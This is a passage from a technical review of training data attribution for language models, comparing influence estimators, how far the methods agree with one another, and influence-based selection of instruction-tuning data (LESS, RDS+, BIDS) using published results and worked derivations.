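On WMT-16, rho and squared error also changed differently as the models grew. Chai and colleagues describe GPTfluence as more stable than Simfluence with increasing model size, citing the slight rise in its rho from 0.92 to 0.93. But GPTfluence's squared error for BLEU rose sixfold, from 7.7 at 410M to 46.3 at 1B, then fell to 24.3 at 2.8B. Simfluence's errors were larger at every size, but they grew fivefold from 410M to 1B.

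There is no equivalent test on understanding tasks. The natural score for an RTE answer is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so a ranking of queries would be mostly ties. A comparison with BLEU would need a different measure, such as how often the simulator predicts the outcome correctly.

### Tuning on one task at a time

If generation tasks were easier to predict by nature, they should also be easier when the model trains on one task alone. Chai and colleagues tested this with the 410M model, without instructions and with only the two simulators. Rho for the loss was as follows:

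| Task | Simfluence | GPTfluence | GPTfluence after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.743 | 0.746 | 0.644 |
| SST-2 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.834 |
| BoolQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.828 |
| WebNLG | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| WMT-16 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Most of the gap between understanding and generation tasks disappears. BoolQ, an understanding task, is now slightly easier to predict than WebNLG, and only RTE is still clearly harder. The two simulators are also nearly tied, so GPTfluence's advantage in ranking queries appears mainly in instruction tuning.

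In these runs, Simfluence's squared error is 0.032 on BoolQ and 0.035 on RTE, compared with 1.189 and 1.477 after instruction tuning, which suggests that the understanding losses moved much less here, or at least more predictably. The difference may arise because instruction prompts list the permitted answers and the model quickly learns to use them, which would reorder the losses early in training. The batch size, learning rate and number of steps also differ between the two settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions or of mixing tasks.

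BLEU provides a contrast. For WebNLG, the single-task runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, five times the rate for instruction tuning. GPTfluence's average error in predicting BLEU was 4.3 points in those runs and 1.7 after instruction tuning, and rho was 0.80 and 0.90 respectively. Predictions were better at the lower learning rate, again as one would expect if small changes lead to good scores.

Giving GPTfluence ten previous losses instead of one improved its predictions on RTE slightly, though the mean squared error stayed at 0.036. This gain was probably measured under single-task tuning too. The appendix table labels these results as instruction tuning, but its one-step figures are identical to the single-task figures for RTE and WebNLG.

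On WebNLG, rho for loss was already 0.985 with one previous loss, so it could hardly rise. Rho for BLEU had room to rise but fell from 0.80 to 0.74. A simulator that starts from ten measured losses instead of one is also given about a tenth of a 96-step run before it predicts anything. That alone could explain a small improvement on a task whose losses change order early, so this experiment is weak evidence that understanding tasks need a longer memory.

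### Tests that keep the query fixed

A different design removes the advantage of "no change". The evaluator chooses one query, retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data, and checks whether the method predicts which subsets lead to a low loss on that query. The evaluator then does the same for other queries and averages the correlations. Differences in difficulty between queries don't raise the average, because each correlation compares models on the same query. "No change" predicts the same loss for every subset, so it cannot rank them.

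This measure is called the linear datamodeling score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts it with retrieval benchmarks, which test whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, the source of AirRep, applies it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model about as large as the 410M Pythia, with 100 retrained models for each dataset. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than for Pythia-410M. The published scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100, so the table divides them by 100:

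| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LESS | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| LoGra (largest version) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Last-layer hidden states | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

All of the gradient-based methods score far below the 0.9 or more that TracIn reached on generation in the other test. On three of the four datasets, similarity of hidden states barely predicts the effect of retraining, although it was very good at finding examples of the same category.

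The FLAN column covers 66 tasks, most with short answers, while Alpaca and Tulu mainly require free text. TracIn, LESS and LoGra all do slightly better on FLAN than on the other two, so there is no sign of a general advantage for generation. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and FLAN's average combines its own generation tasks with the rest. On SafeRLHF, which mixes safe and unsafe responses, even plain word overlap reached 0.25, perhaps because the model's loss depends largely on how many unsafe examples a subset contains.

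An earlier result on generation is consistent with this. When Deng and colleagues ranked training examples for queries that asked for dialogue summaries, SGD-influence reached a rho of at most 0.33. That experiment and the AirRep tests differ from the Pythia comparison in model, optimiser settings and data, but both measure the effect of training data on a fixed query, which is closer to the purpose of an influence estimate.

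The retrieval benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and the results depended on the design of each evaluation. These tests are less useful here because none of them measures whether a method predicts losses equally well on entailment and translation.

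When a fixed query's loss varies little between training subsets, noise from the random seed limits how well any estimate can correlate with the measured losses. Suppose the choice of subset shifts a translation query's loss by about 0.01 and the seed shifts it by another 0.01. Even a perfect estimate of the subset's effect would then have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured losses. If the subset shifts an entailment query's loss by 0.1 and the seed still adds 0.01, the limit is above 0.99. A method that is equally good on both tasks would look worse on translation, whereas the test that ranks queries is biased in the opposite direction. Training several models on each subset and averaging their losses reduces the noise, and comparing the losses from different seeds shows the highest correlation possible for each task.

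Anyone can check part of this without new training runs, because Chai and colleagues released the records of their runs. With these records, one can calculate how well predicting no change in loss, or predicting the average of earlier runs, would have scored on each task. One can also rank the held-out runs for each query by predicted and by actual final loss. Five runs give only a coarse ranking, but the average agreement between the two rankings over many queries would show whether GPTfluence's predictions distinguish the runs on both RTE and WMT-16.

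## Whether methods agree with one another, and whether agreement depends on the task

Claim (d) was that two methods that agree on one task also agree on another. Testing this needs no retraining, so the evidence covers newer and larger models than the Pythia comparison did. Methods that use the same source of information, such as gradients, often agree, while methods that use different sources have mostly disagreed on every task so far. But nobody seems to have compared the same methods on label tasks and long-text tasks in one model, so it is still unclear whether claim (d) holds across understanding and generation.

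### Early results on BERT

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT as a classifier on two understanding tasks, SST-2 and the entailment dataset MNLI. They scored 500 training examples for each of 100 queries and measured agreement between methods by Spearman's rho, averaged over the queries. The influence function and the plain dot product of gradients ranked the examples in much the same order, and the length-normalised versions of these two methods also agreed closely with each other. Gradient-based methods correlated only modestly with similarity of hidden states.

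Two methods can agree because they share a bias. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used training examples as queries and checked how often each method ranked the example itself first. On SST-2, the cosine of gradients did so for 95.9% of the examples, but the influence function and the dot product did so for only 0.01%. A few training examples had such large gradients that they ranked at the top for any query. So some of the agreement between the influence function and the dot product probably reflects gradient size and depends little on the query.

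Methods can also disagree and be equally useful. For each of 50 queries, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured the change in the probability of the class it had originally predicted:

| Method that chose the examples | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
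| Hidden states (Euclidean distance) | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

Removing 500 examples from SST-2 had nearly the same effect whichever of the three methods chose them, about 25 times the effect of removing examples at random. Many reviews support the same label, so two methods can choose different reviews and have the same effect. On MNLI, the hidden-state method did best when 50 examples were removed and worst when 500 were. The best method therefore depended on the dataset and on how much data was removed, even though both tasks test understanding.

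### Twelve methods on five datasets

Schoenegger and Roth ran the broadest comparison so far. They took seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, and tuned each one with LoRA on five datasets. Three come from the Tulu 3 instructions: a general mixture, a set of maths problems and a set of coding problems. The other two are SQuAD v2, which has questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable, and a fact-tracing dataset from the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues. For each of the 35 tuned models, Schoenegger and Roth compared these methods on 1,000 random documents:

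| Source of information | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | raw, scaled to equal length, Adam-adjusted, Hessian-adjusted |
| Internal states | last token, average over tokens, summary of attention patterns |
| Embedding models | two separate models |
| Word overlap | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard |

Schoenegger and Roth wanted every method to represent a document as a vector, so their word-overlap methods describe each document by its BM25 scores against the training documents. Unlike in a search engine, two documents therefore count as similar if they share words with the same training documents, even if they have few words in common themselves. This may explain some odd matches, such as the sets of unrelated non-English texts that BM25 retrieved on the general mixture.

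They measured agreement in three ways. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the vectors behind the scores and involves no query. For each method, take the dot product of every pair of documents and put the results in a table. With K and M as the two methods' tables after centring, CKA is the cosine between them:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

CKA is close to 1 if both methods give high similarity to the same pairs of documents, but it can also be high when they agree only that each document resembles itself. Suppose each of 1,000 vectors has length 1 and the dot products between different documents are random under both methods. If those dot products have a typical size of 0.01, the diagonals of the tables push CKA up to about 0.91. With a typical size of 0.1, it would be only 0.09. Gradients have so many entries that unrelated ones may well be nearly perpendicular,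 so a high CKA between two gradient-based methods calls for some caution. Schoenegger and Roth also computed a version restricted to each document's 25 nearest neighbours, which should be less affected by this problem.

Rank correlation compares the scores themselves, using Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau averaged over the queries. Schoenegger and Roth added rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

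The last measure, pairwise predictability, tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. For each query, it works as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 random pairs of documents.
2. For each pair, subtract method i's score for one document from its score for the other.
3. Record which of the two documents method j ranks higher.
4. Fit a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs, with the score difference as its only input and no intercept.
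5. Measure how often it predicts method j's order correctly on the remaining 20%.

Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. The published figures average this accuracy over queries.

### Agreement within and between families

The methods clustered mainly by their source of information. Gradient-based methods had similar vectors and predicted one another's pairwise choices well, as did the two embedding models. In rank correlation, only the embedding models formed a clear group, and the correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible.

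Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family, and not for all of those. The only pairs from different families to exceed 0.65 combined a word-overlap method with an embedding model. Within the same family, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients had an accuracy of 0.56 on the general instructions and 0.67 to 0.76 on the other four datasets, so their average over all five was at most 0.72.

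BM25 and the attention summary had a relatively high CKA but weak rank correlation and low predictability. CKA gives most weight to the largest entries in the tables, while a rank correlation counts every document equally, so the two measures can differ.

A lack of correlation between gradients and embeddings limits how accurate both can be. If two rankings have a Spearman's rho of zero for a query, the squares of their correlations with any third ranking, such as the true leave-one-out effects, add up to at most 1. An uncorrelated gradient-based method and embedding method therefore could not both have a rho above 0.71 with the true effects. If the gradient-based method had a rho of 0.9, the embedding method could reach at most 0.44.

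### Pairwise agreement is rank correlation without its sign

Schoenegger and Roth argue that methods can agree strongly on pairs of documents even when their rankings of the whole dataset hardly correlate. They report this for gradient similarity and Hessian-adjusted gradients, and suggest it could explain why methods from different families have often performed about equally well in practical tests. But Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, also compares documents in pairs, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

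The logistic regression has only one weight. If the weight is positive, the regression predicts that method j puts each pair in the same order as method i. If it is negative, it predicts the opposite order. The size of the weight affects the predicted probabilities but not which document comes first. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The regression learns from the training pairs which sign works better, so for each query

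accuracy ≈ (1 + |τ|)/2

This is a derivation from the published formulas, and Schoenegger and Roth do not report it. A few extreme scores could make the regression choose the wrong sign, but that would lower the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore needs a tau of about 0.5 or more in size. Their figures translate as follows:

| Pair of methods | Accuracy | Average size of τ |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently reached only within families | above 0.75 | above 0.5 |
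| Word overlap with embeddings, best pairs | above 0.65 | above 0.3 |
| Adam- and Hessian-adjusted gradients, general instructions | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| The same two methods, other datasets | 0.67 to 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.52 |

High accuracy and a negligible average correlation can occur together if the sign of τ changes from query to query. Suppose two methods have τ = +0.6 on one query and τ = −0.6 on another. They put 80% of the pairs in the same order for the first query and 20% for the second. The regression uses a positive weight for the first and a negative weight for the second, so its accuracy is 0.8 on both, while the average τ is zero. But on the second query, the documents that one method ranks as most helpful are mostly near the bottom of the other's list, so the high accuracy there doesn't show that the methods agree.

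It isn't obvious why the signs should cancel for Hessian-adjusted gradients. Schoenegger and Roth use DataInf's approximation, which adjusts each gradient by subtracting part of its overlap with each training gradient separately and averaging the results. If the damping is the same throughout, the shares removed along perpendicular directions in parameter space add up to less than 1, so at most one direction can lose more than half of its contribution. Unless that direction dominates the dot products, the ranking should stay close to the one from raw gradients, as it did for BERT.

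A sign convention is another possible cause. The influence formula in Schoenegger and Roth's paper has a minus sign that the gradient dot product lacks. If their program kept it, the two rankings would be nearly reversed for every query. The regression would correct for this, but the average correlation would be strongly negative rather than negligible, unless the convention varied between runs. They have released their code, and listing tau for each query would show which explanation is right.

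Their comparison of the measures also suggests that the signs of the taus matter. If nearly all the taus were positive, average accuracy would be a simple function of average tau, and clustering the methods by either one would give almost the same groups. But the two clusterings had a correlation of only 0.30. This evidence is weak because the published figures for the predictability clusters are inconsistent. The correlation between these clusters across different models and datasets is 0.79 in the text but 0.16 in an appendix table.

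Pairwise agreement was strong only within families, so it does not explain why methods from different families have performed similarly. For most pairs from different families, accuracy was 0.65 or less, which means that the average size of tau was no more than about 0.3. The BERT removal tests suggest that these methods perform similarly because they find different examples that are about equally useful.

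The accuracies also overstate how easily a fast method could replace a slow one. The regression for each query learns from 1,600 pairs, which include about 96% of the 1,000 documents, so the slow method has already scored nearly all of them. Finding only the sign, meaning whether the two methods tend to order pairs the same way or in reverse, would take far fewer scores. If the methods order 80% of pairs the same way, a majority vote over 15 separate pairs, or 30 documents, would find the right sign more than 99% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.56, even knowing the sign for certain would barely help predict the slow method's order.

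### How much the task matters

Schoenegger and Roth describe agreement between families as "low and task-dependent" in their abstract, but write in their results that it "appears largely invariant to task". The second description fits their numbers better. The one large difference between tasks that they quantify in the text is within a family, where agreement between two gradient-based methods drops to 0.56 on general instructions.

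They also fitted a statistical model to the agreement scores and checked how much less of the variation it explained without the dataset or the base model. To compare clusterings, they drew a tree for each dataset and model that joins the most similar methods first, then correlated the heights at which each pair of methods joins. The last two columns average their published correlations:

| Measure | Variation lost without dataset | Variation lost without base model | Trees from different datasets, same model | Trees from different models, same dataset |
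|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.69% | 0.99% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Pairwise predictability | 0.77% | 0.67% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The dataset had a tiny effect on every measure, at most 1.3%, for the version of CKA that uses 25 neighbours. But the statistical model can detect only some kinds of task dependence. It estimates a single shift for each dataset, applied equally to all pairs of methods, and treats any differences between pairs in how they respond to the dataset as noise. Suppose methods A and B have an agreement of 0.8 on maths and 0.6 on code, while C and D have 0.6 on maths and 0.8 on code. The average is 0.7 on both datasets, so the estimated effect of the dataset is zero, even though each pair's agreement depends heavily on the dataset.

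The trees can show such changes. They differ more between datasets than between models, so the task has some effect on which methods agree. But the correlations are still 0.75 or higher, so the main groups remain when the task changes.

Schoenegger and Roth also inspected examples by hand. For six pairs of methods, they looked for the document whose five nearest neighbours overlapped most between the two methods. These are the best cases on each dataset, as the number of shared neighbours out of five:

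| Pair of methods | General | Maths | Code | SQuAD v2 | Fact tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw gradients and embeddings | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Raw gradients and last-token states | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| BM25 and embeddings | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| BM25 and last-token states | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Embeddings and last-token states | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

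Raw gradients and BM25 never shared more than two neighbours. Agreement between other pairs of methods varied by dataset, but not with answer length. The column totals are 14 and 20 for SQuAD v2 and fact tracing, which have short answers, and 21, 14 and 15 for the three datasets with longer answers.

The kind of resemblance the methods detected depended on the task more clearly than their overall level of agreement did. On maths and code, the shared neighbours tended to have the same structure, such as a solution broken into steps. On SQuAD v2 and fact tracing, they more often had the same type of question or answer. Raw gradients, last-token states and embeddings also grouped together instructions about how the model should behave, so a refusal of an unsafe request could appear beside a statement of the model's knowledge cutoff. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates instead.

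These inspections all used Olmo 3, which did not learn every task well. On held-out fact-tracing questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 9.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while the other six models scored between 37 and 62. A model that has barely learned a task may produce different gradients from one that has learned it well.

### Agreement on the highest-ranked documents

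Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 web documents with both BM25 and influence functions, then counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked documents the two methods shared. A correlation over 1,000 documents, by contrast, depends mostly on documents that nobody would look at. They tested six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using 100 prompts together with each model's own continuation.

For OLMo2-1B, BM25 and EK-FAC shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with about 0.1% expected for two unrelated rankings. Two rankings can agree this far above chance at the top and still correlate weakly overall. EK-FAC's top 1,000 included 34% of BM25's top 100, and BM25's top 1,000 included 28% of EK-FAC's top 100.

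When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with the plain gradient dot product, the overlap in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. Schoenegger and Roth did not use EK-FAC, so some of the disagreement they found between gradients and word overlap may come from rough estimates of the curvature. Anders and colleagues also ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so a harmful document could count towards the overlap, whereas Schoenegger and Roth ranked the most helpful documents first.

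The overlap varied between prompts, from almost complete to none. The top three documents from the two methods matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include…" but had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice…". The first prompt has a definite topic with distinctive words and the second doesn't. This may explain the difference, but Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by topic to check. The type of task can't explain it, because both prompts ask for free continuation.

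An overlap of 11% is too small for BM25 to replace the influence function, and filtering with BM25 first would lose many of the documents that the influence function ranks highest. Anders and colleagues tested how well BM25 scores separate the influence function's top 100 documents from 100 random ones. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.83 when they used influence scores to separate BM25's top 100 from random documents. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a fast substitute from the same family as the slow method.

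### Agreement can change while the task stays the same

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu and colleagues varied the training data and kept the form of the answer fixed. They tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that each return a constant value, and asked questions with one-token answers. A method succeeds if it ranks the documents about the right function highest.

When each function appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. BM25 also did well because every function has a distinctive name, so the two methods must often have chosen the same document. When each function appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them while BM25 still did well, so most of their agreement disappeared. A researcher who compared an entailment dataset with little repetition to a translation dataset with a lot of it could easily mistake the effect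 of repetition for an effect of the task.

The details of a method can matter as much as its family. In a test by Yu and colleagues with 50 documents per function, plus distractors that imitate the form of the question, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. It found all of them when they used a loss that doesn't shrink the gradients of tokens the model already predicts confidently, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The two versions therefore shared only about 1% of their top 50 documents, a smaller share than BM25 and EK-FAC had in common in their top 100 in the study by Anders and colleagues.

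### Labels could create agreement

Schoenegger and Roth tested only text generation and note that agreement may differ in simpler classification tasks. SQuAD v2 and the fact-tracing dataset are the closest to language understanding tasks, since their answers are a few words long, but neither requires the model to choose from a fixed set of labels.

The rank correlations in their study were considerably lower than those for BERT. Labels could be part of the reason. Suppose half the training examples have the answer "yes" and half "no", and the correct answer to the query is "yes". If two methods both rank every "yes" example above every "no" example but are otherwise random, they order about half of all pairs the same way because of the label. They agree on the other pairs only by chance. Kendall's tau is then about 0.5 and Spearman's rho about 0.75, although the methods agree only about the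 label. A translation dataset has no such labels, so the same two methods could have a correlation near zero there without being any worse at identifying individual examples.

This derivation covers an extreme case, and the modest correlations on BERT show that its gradients and hidden states did not both separate the labels so cleanly. The studies also differ in their models, the parameters used for the gradients, and the number of documents. A direct test would compare the same methods on RTE and WMT-16 in one instruction-tuned model and report tau for each query. For RTE, it would calculate tau separately among the examples with each label.

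## Whether data influential for one task helps another

Claim (b) was that a training example influential for one task is also influential for another. One practical test is data selection, in which researchers score a pool of training examples for a target task, train a model on the highest-scoring ones, and measure its performance on the target task and on others. The result on the target task also tests the scores, because a model trained on well-chosen data should outperform one trained on a random sample of the same size.

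Data chosen by influence often helps the target task, but in newer comparisons random samples and selection methods that use less compute frequently help just as much. There is much less evidence about whether the chosen data helps other tasks. No published study seems to have chosen data for entailment and then tested it on translation, or the other way round.

### From one entailment dataset to another

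Kocijan and Bowman (2020) used influence functions to choose data for transfer learning, where a model trains on one dataset to do better on another. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the entailment dataset SNLI and estimated each SNLI example's influence on the loss on MNLI. Influence functions don't cover a change of output layer between tasks, but the two datasets have the same output format, so the model could keep its layer.

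About 40% of the SNLI examples had scores indicating they were helpful. Kocijan and Bowman retrained RoBERTa on the best-ranked and worst-ranked 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. They also tried middle-ranked examples and random samples. Both the best-ranked and the worst-ranked examples gave much lower accuracy on MNLI than random samples did. The middle-ranked examples did about as well as random ones or slightly better, and no subset beat the full dataset.

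Kocijan and Bowman suspected two causes. Influence functions become more fragile as networks grow, and RoBERTa was very large by the standards of the study that found this. A lower loss also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. But they point out that both causes would only add noise, and a noisy ranking should do about as well as a random sample, not far worse. They found no pattern in the selected examples and ended the project.

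Gradient size is another possible cause, although they did not test it. Examples the model predicts badly have large gradients and so tend to get large positive or negative scores. Ambiguous and mislabelled examples could therefore collect at both ends of the ranking, with ordinary ones in the middle.

### How LESS chooses data

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, had more success with a method designed for instruction tuning, whose scores NN-CIFT later learned to imitate. It works as follows:

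1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. This warm-up is needed because the scores depend on checkpoints, and the checkpoints of the final run would depend on the data that the scores select.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of each query and the update that the Adam optimiser would make for each training example. Adam's running averages come from the warm-up.
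3. Shorten each vector by random projection, from 135 million numbers to 8,192 for Llama-2-7B.
4. Average the query gradients within each subtask, such as one school subject. Compute the cosine between this average and each training example's update, and add up the cosines over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
5. Give each training example its highest score on any subtask, and keep the top 5% of the pool.

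With u_z for the Adam update and ḡ for the average query gradient, the score in step 4 is

score(z, subtask) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(ḡ(θᵢ), u_z(θᵢ))

Using cosine similarity prevents a bias towards short answers. With plain dot products, this bias made accuracy lower than with random selection on two of the three target tasks.

The pool had about 270,000 examples. The target tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions about a passage, in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems with worked solutions). These are the scores for Llama-2-7B:

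| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS clearly beat the other selectors here. Training on the 5% of the data it selected also beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine combinations of model and task that Xia and colleagues tested. The warm-up was essential, since data selected using gradients from the untuned model did hardly better on average than a random sample (46.2 against 46.0).

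The results on MMLU depended on the model. None of the training examples had a negative score for MMLU, which would mean they all help. Training on the whole pool did raise Llama-2-7B from 45.6 to 51.6, but it lowered Mistral-7B from 62.4 to 60.4. LESS's selection reached 61.8 on Mistral, better than the whole pool but worse than no tuning.

LESS selected different kinds of data for the three tasks. It selected mostly FLAN examples for MMLU and mostly worked reasoning for BBH. For TyDiQA, it drew heavily on Dolly, a set of human-written instructions that includes many questions about a passage. If claim (b) held broadly, the selections should have been more alike.

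Training data in one language can still be influential for a task in another. For a Bengali question from TyDiQA, the examples ranked first by BM25 and hidden states were in Bengali but came from unrelated tasks, such as hate-speech detection. LESS ranked an English question about a passage first. This is a single example, but it suggests that LESS's ranking depended more on the type of task than on the language.

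### Data chosen with one model for another

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, so it would help if a small model could be used to select data for a large one. Llama-2-13B scored 54.6 on MMLU, 57.5 on TyDiQA and 49.9 on BBH with data selected using Llama-2-7B, compared with 54.0, 54.6 and 50.6 with data selected using Llama-2-13B itself. The data selected using Llama-2-7B also worked for Mistral-7B, a model from another family.

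Training Llama-2-7B on data selected with smaller Pythia models had little or no benefit over training it on a random sample. On TyDiQA, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7 with data selected using Pythia models of 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and 52.7 with a random sample. These were single runs. Xia and colleagues explain that data selected with one model should also suit another when the dot products between examples' gradients are about the same in both. That is less likely when one model is much weaker.

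A small model's size alone doesn't determine how well it selects training data for a larger one. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) also used small models to choose data for Llama-2-7B. Data chosen with two 135-million-parameter versions of SmolLM matched or beat randomly selected data on all five target tasks, but data chosen with Pythia-160M was no better than random on several.

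### Newer comparisons with cheaper selectors

Nayak and colleagues compared three measures of how close a training example is to the queries: LESS's gradients, a separate embedding model, and RDS+, which averages hidden states and gives later tokens more weight. For each measure, they sorted a pool of about 198,000 examples into ten groups by distance from the queries and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group.

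With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily with distance on all five tasks. With the other measures, distance hardly predicted the loss, and sometimes the farthest group had the lowest loss. LESS therefore predicts query loss, as an influence estimate should. But in the nearest group, the data chosen by embeddings gave better test scores than LESS's data on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss. The query sets were tiny, so a low loss on them need not mean a good test score. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had only eight query problems but 1,319 test problems.

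With subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, and random samples were competitive on programming problems at the larger sizes. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a newer data pool, RDS+ and embeddings matched or beat LESS on test scores.

They also found that LESS's rule for selecting examples was weak. It ranks each example by its best match to any query, so examples that match a few queries can fill most of the selection. Going through the queries in turn and selecting the best remaining example for each usually worked better. Some of LESS's poor results elsewhere may therefore come from this rule rather than from the gradients.

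Gradient-based methods score a group of examples by adding up their individual scores, so they can also select many near-duplicates. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), a method that accounts for this overlap beat both LESS and ordinary influence functions on six of seven tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary influence functions, which differ from that method only in lacking the overlap correction, did worse than random selection on most of the tasks.

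Similarity is more practical for large pools because it needs no gradients. At the speed Xia and colleagues reported, LESS would need about 15 days on one GPU for 2 million examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that a model trained on data chosen by RDS+ from the Tulu 3 pool beat both random selection and the officially released model tuned on Tulu 3. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), using compressed hidden states to select 100,000 examples from a pool of 2 million gave an average over four benchmarks that was 1.54 points higher than with RDS+ and 0.61 points higher than with the whole pool.

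### Tasks that attract too much of the selection

LESS compares an example's scores on different tasks and keeps the highest, which is fair only if the scores have the same scale. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the scales differ. They chose data for seven benchmarks at once from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning examples, using the same number of queries for each benchmark. The benchmarks included HumanEval and MBPP for programming, GSM-Plus and MATH for maths, and IFEval for following precise instructions.

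The table gives Dai and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B with 10% of the pool, from the January 2025 version of their paper. BIDS is the method they propose. The last column counts each example LESS chose towards the benchmark on which its average score was highest.

| Benchmark | Random | Hidden states | LESS | BIDS | Examples chosen by LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.8 | 50.0 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 1,247 |
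| MBPP | 50.6 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 5,220 |
| BBH | 65.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.1 | 4,292 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 64.9 | 9,304 |
| GSM-Plus | 43.9 | 39.3 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 6,441 |
| MATH | 24.0 | 22.4 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 2,073 |
| IFEval | 17.8 | 18.3 | 19.3 | 23.4 | 280 |
| Average | 44.9 | 44.6 | 44.4 | 46.0 | |

Almost a third of LESS's selection went to MMLU, yet LESS scored slightly lower on MMLU than random selection did. IFEval received only 1% of the selection and gained 1.5 points. A high average score for a task therefore doesn't mean that more data will improve performance on it.

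Dai and colleagues claim in their abstract that the bias also harms the tasks it favours. MMLU scores differed from random selection by +0.2, −0.2 and −0.5 points with 5%, 10% and 15% of the pool, so the extra data seems to have been more useless than harmful. BBH lost two to three points while it received a fairly typical share of the data.

The imbalance between tasks is real, but which task it favours also depends on how the scores are combined. LESS averages them over a task's queries. When Dai and colleagues instead ranked examples by their highest score on any single query and counted them in the same way, HumanEval came first with 6,049 examples and MMLU last with 742.

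BIDS makes two changes. It first puts all queries on the same scale by subtracting the mean score for each query and dividing by the standard deviation. It then selects one example at a time, choosing the one whose score on some query most exceeds the average score of the examples already selected. Here is an invented case with four training examples, one query about general knowledge and one about following instructions:

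| Example | Knowledge score | Instruction score | Knowledge, normalised | Instruction, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.000 | 1.10 | −1.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.009 | −0.88 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.008 | −1.10 | 0.57 |

Selecting the two examples with the highest original scores gives A and B, both for the knowledge query. C is the best example for the instruction query, but its highest original score is only a fifth of B's. After normalisation, C scores 0.85, close to B's 0.88.

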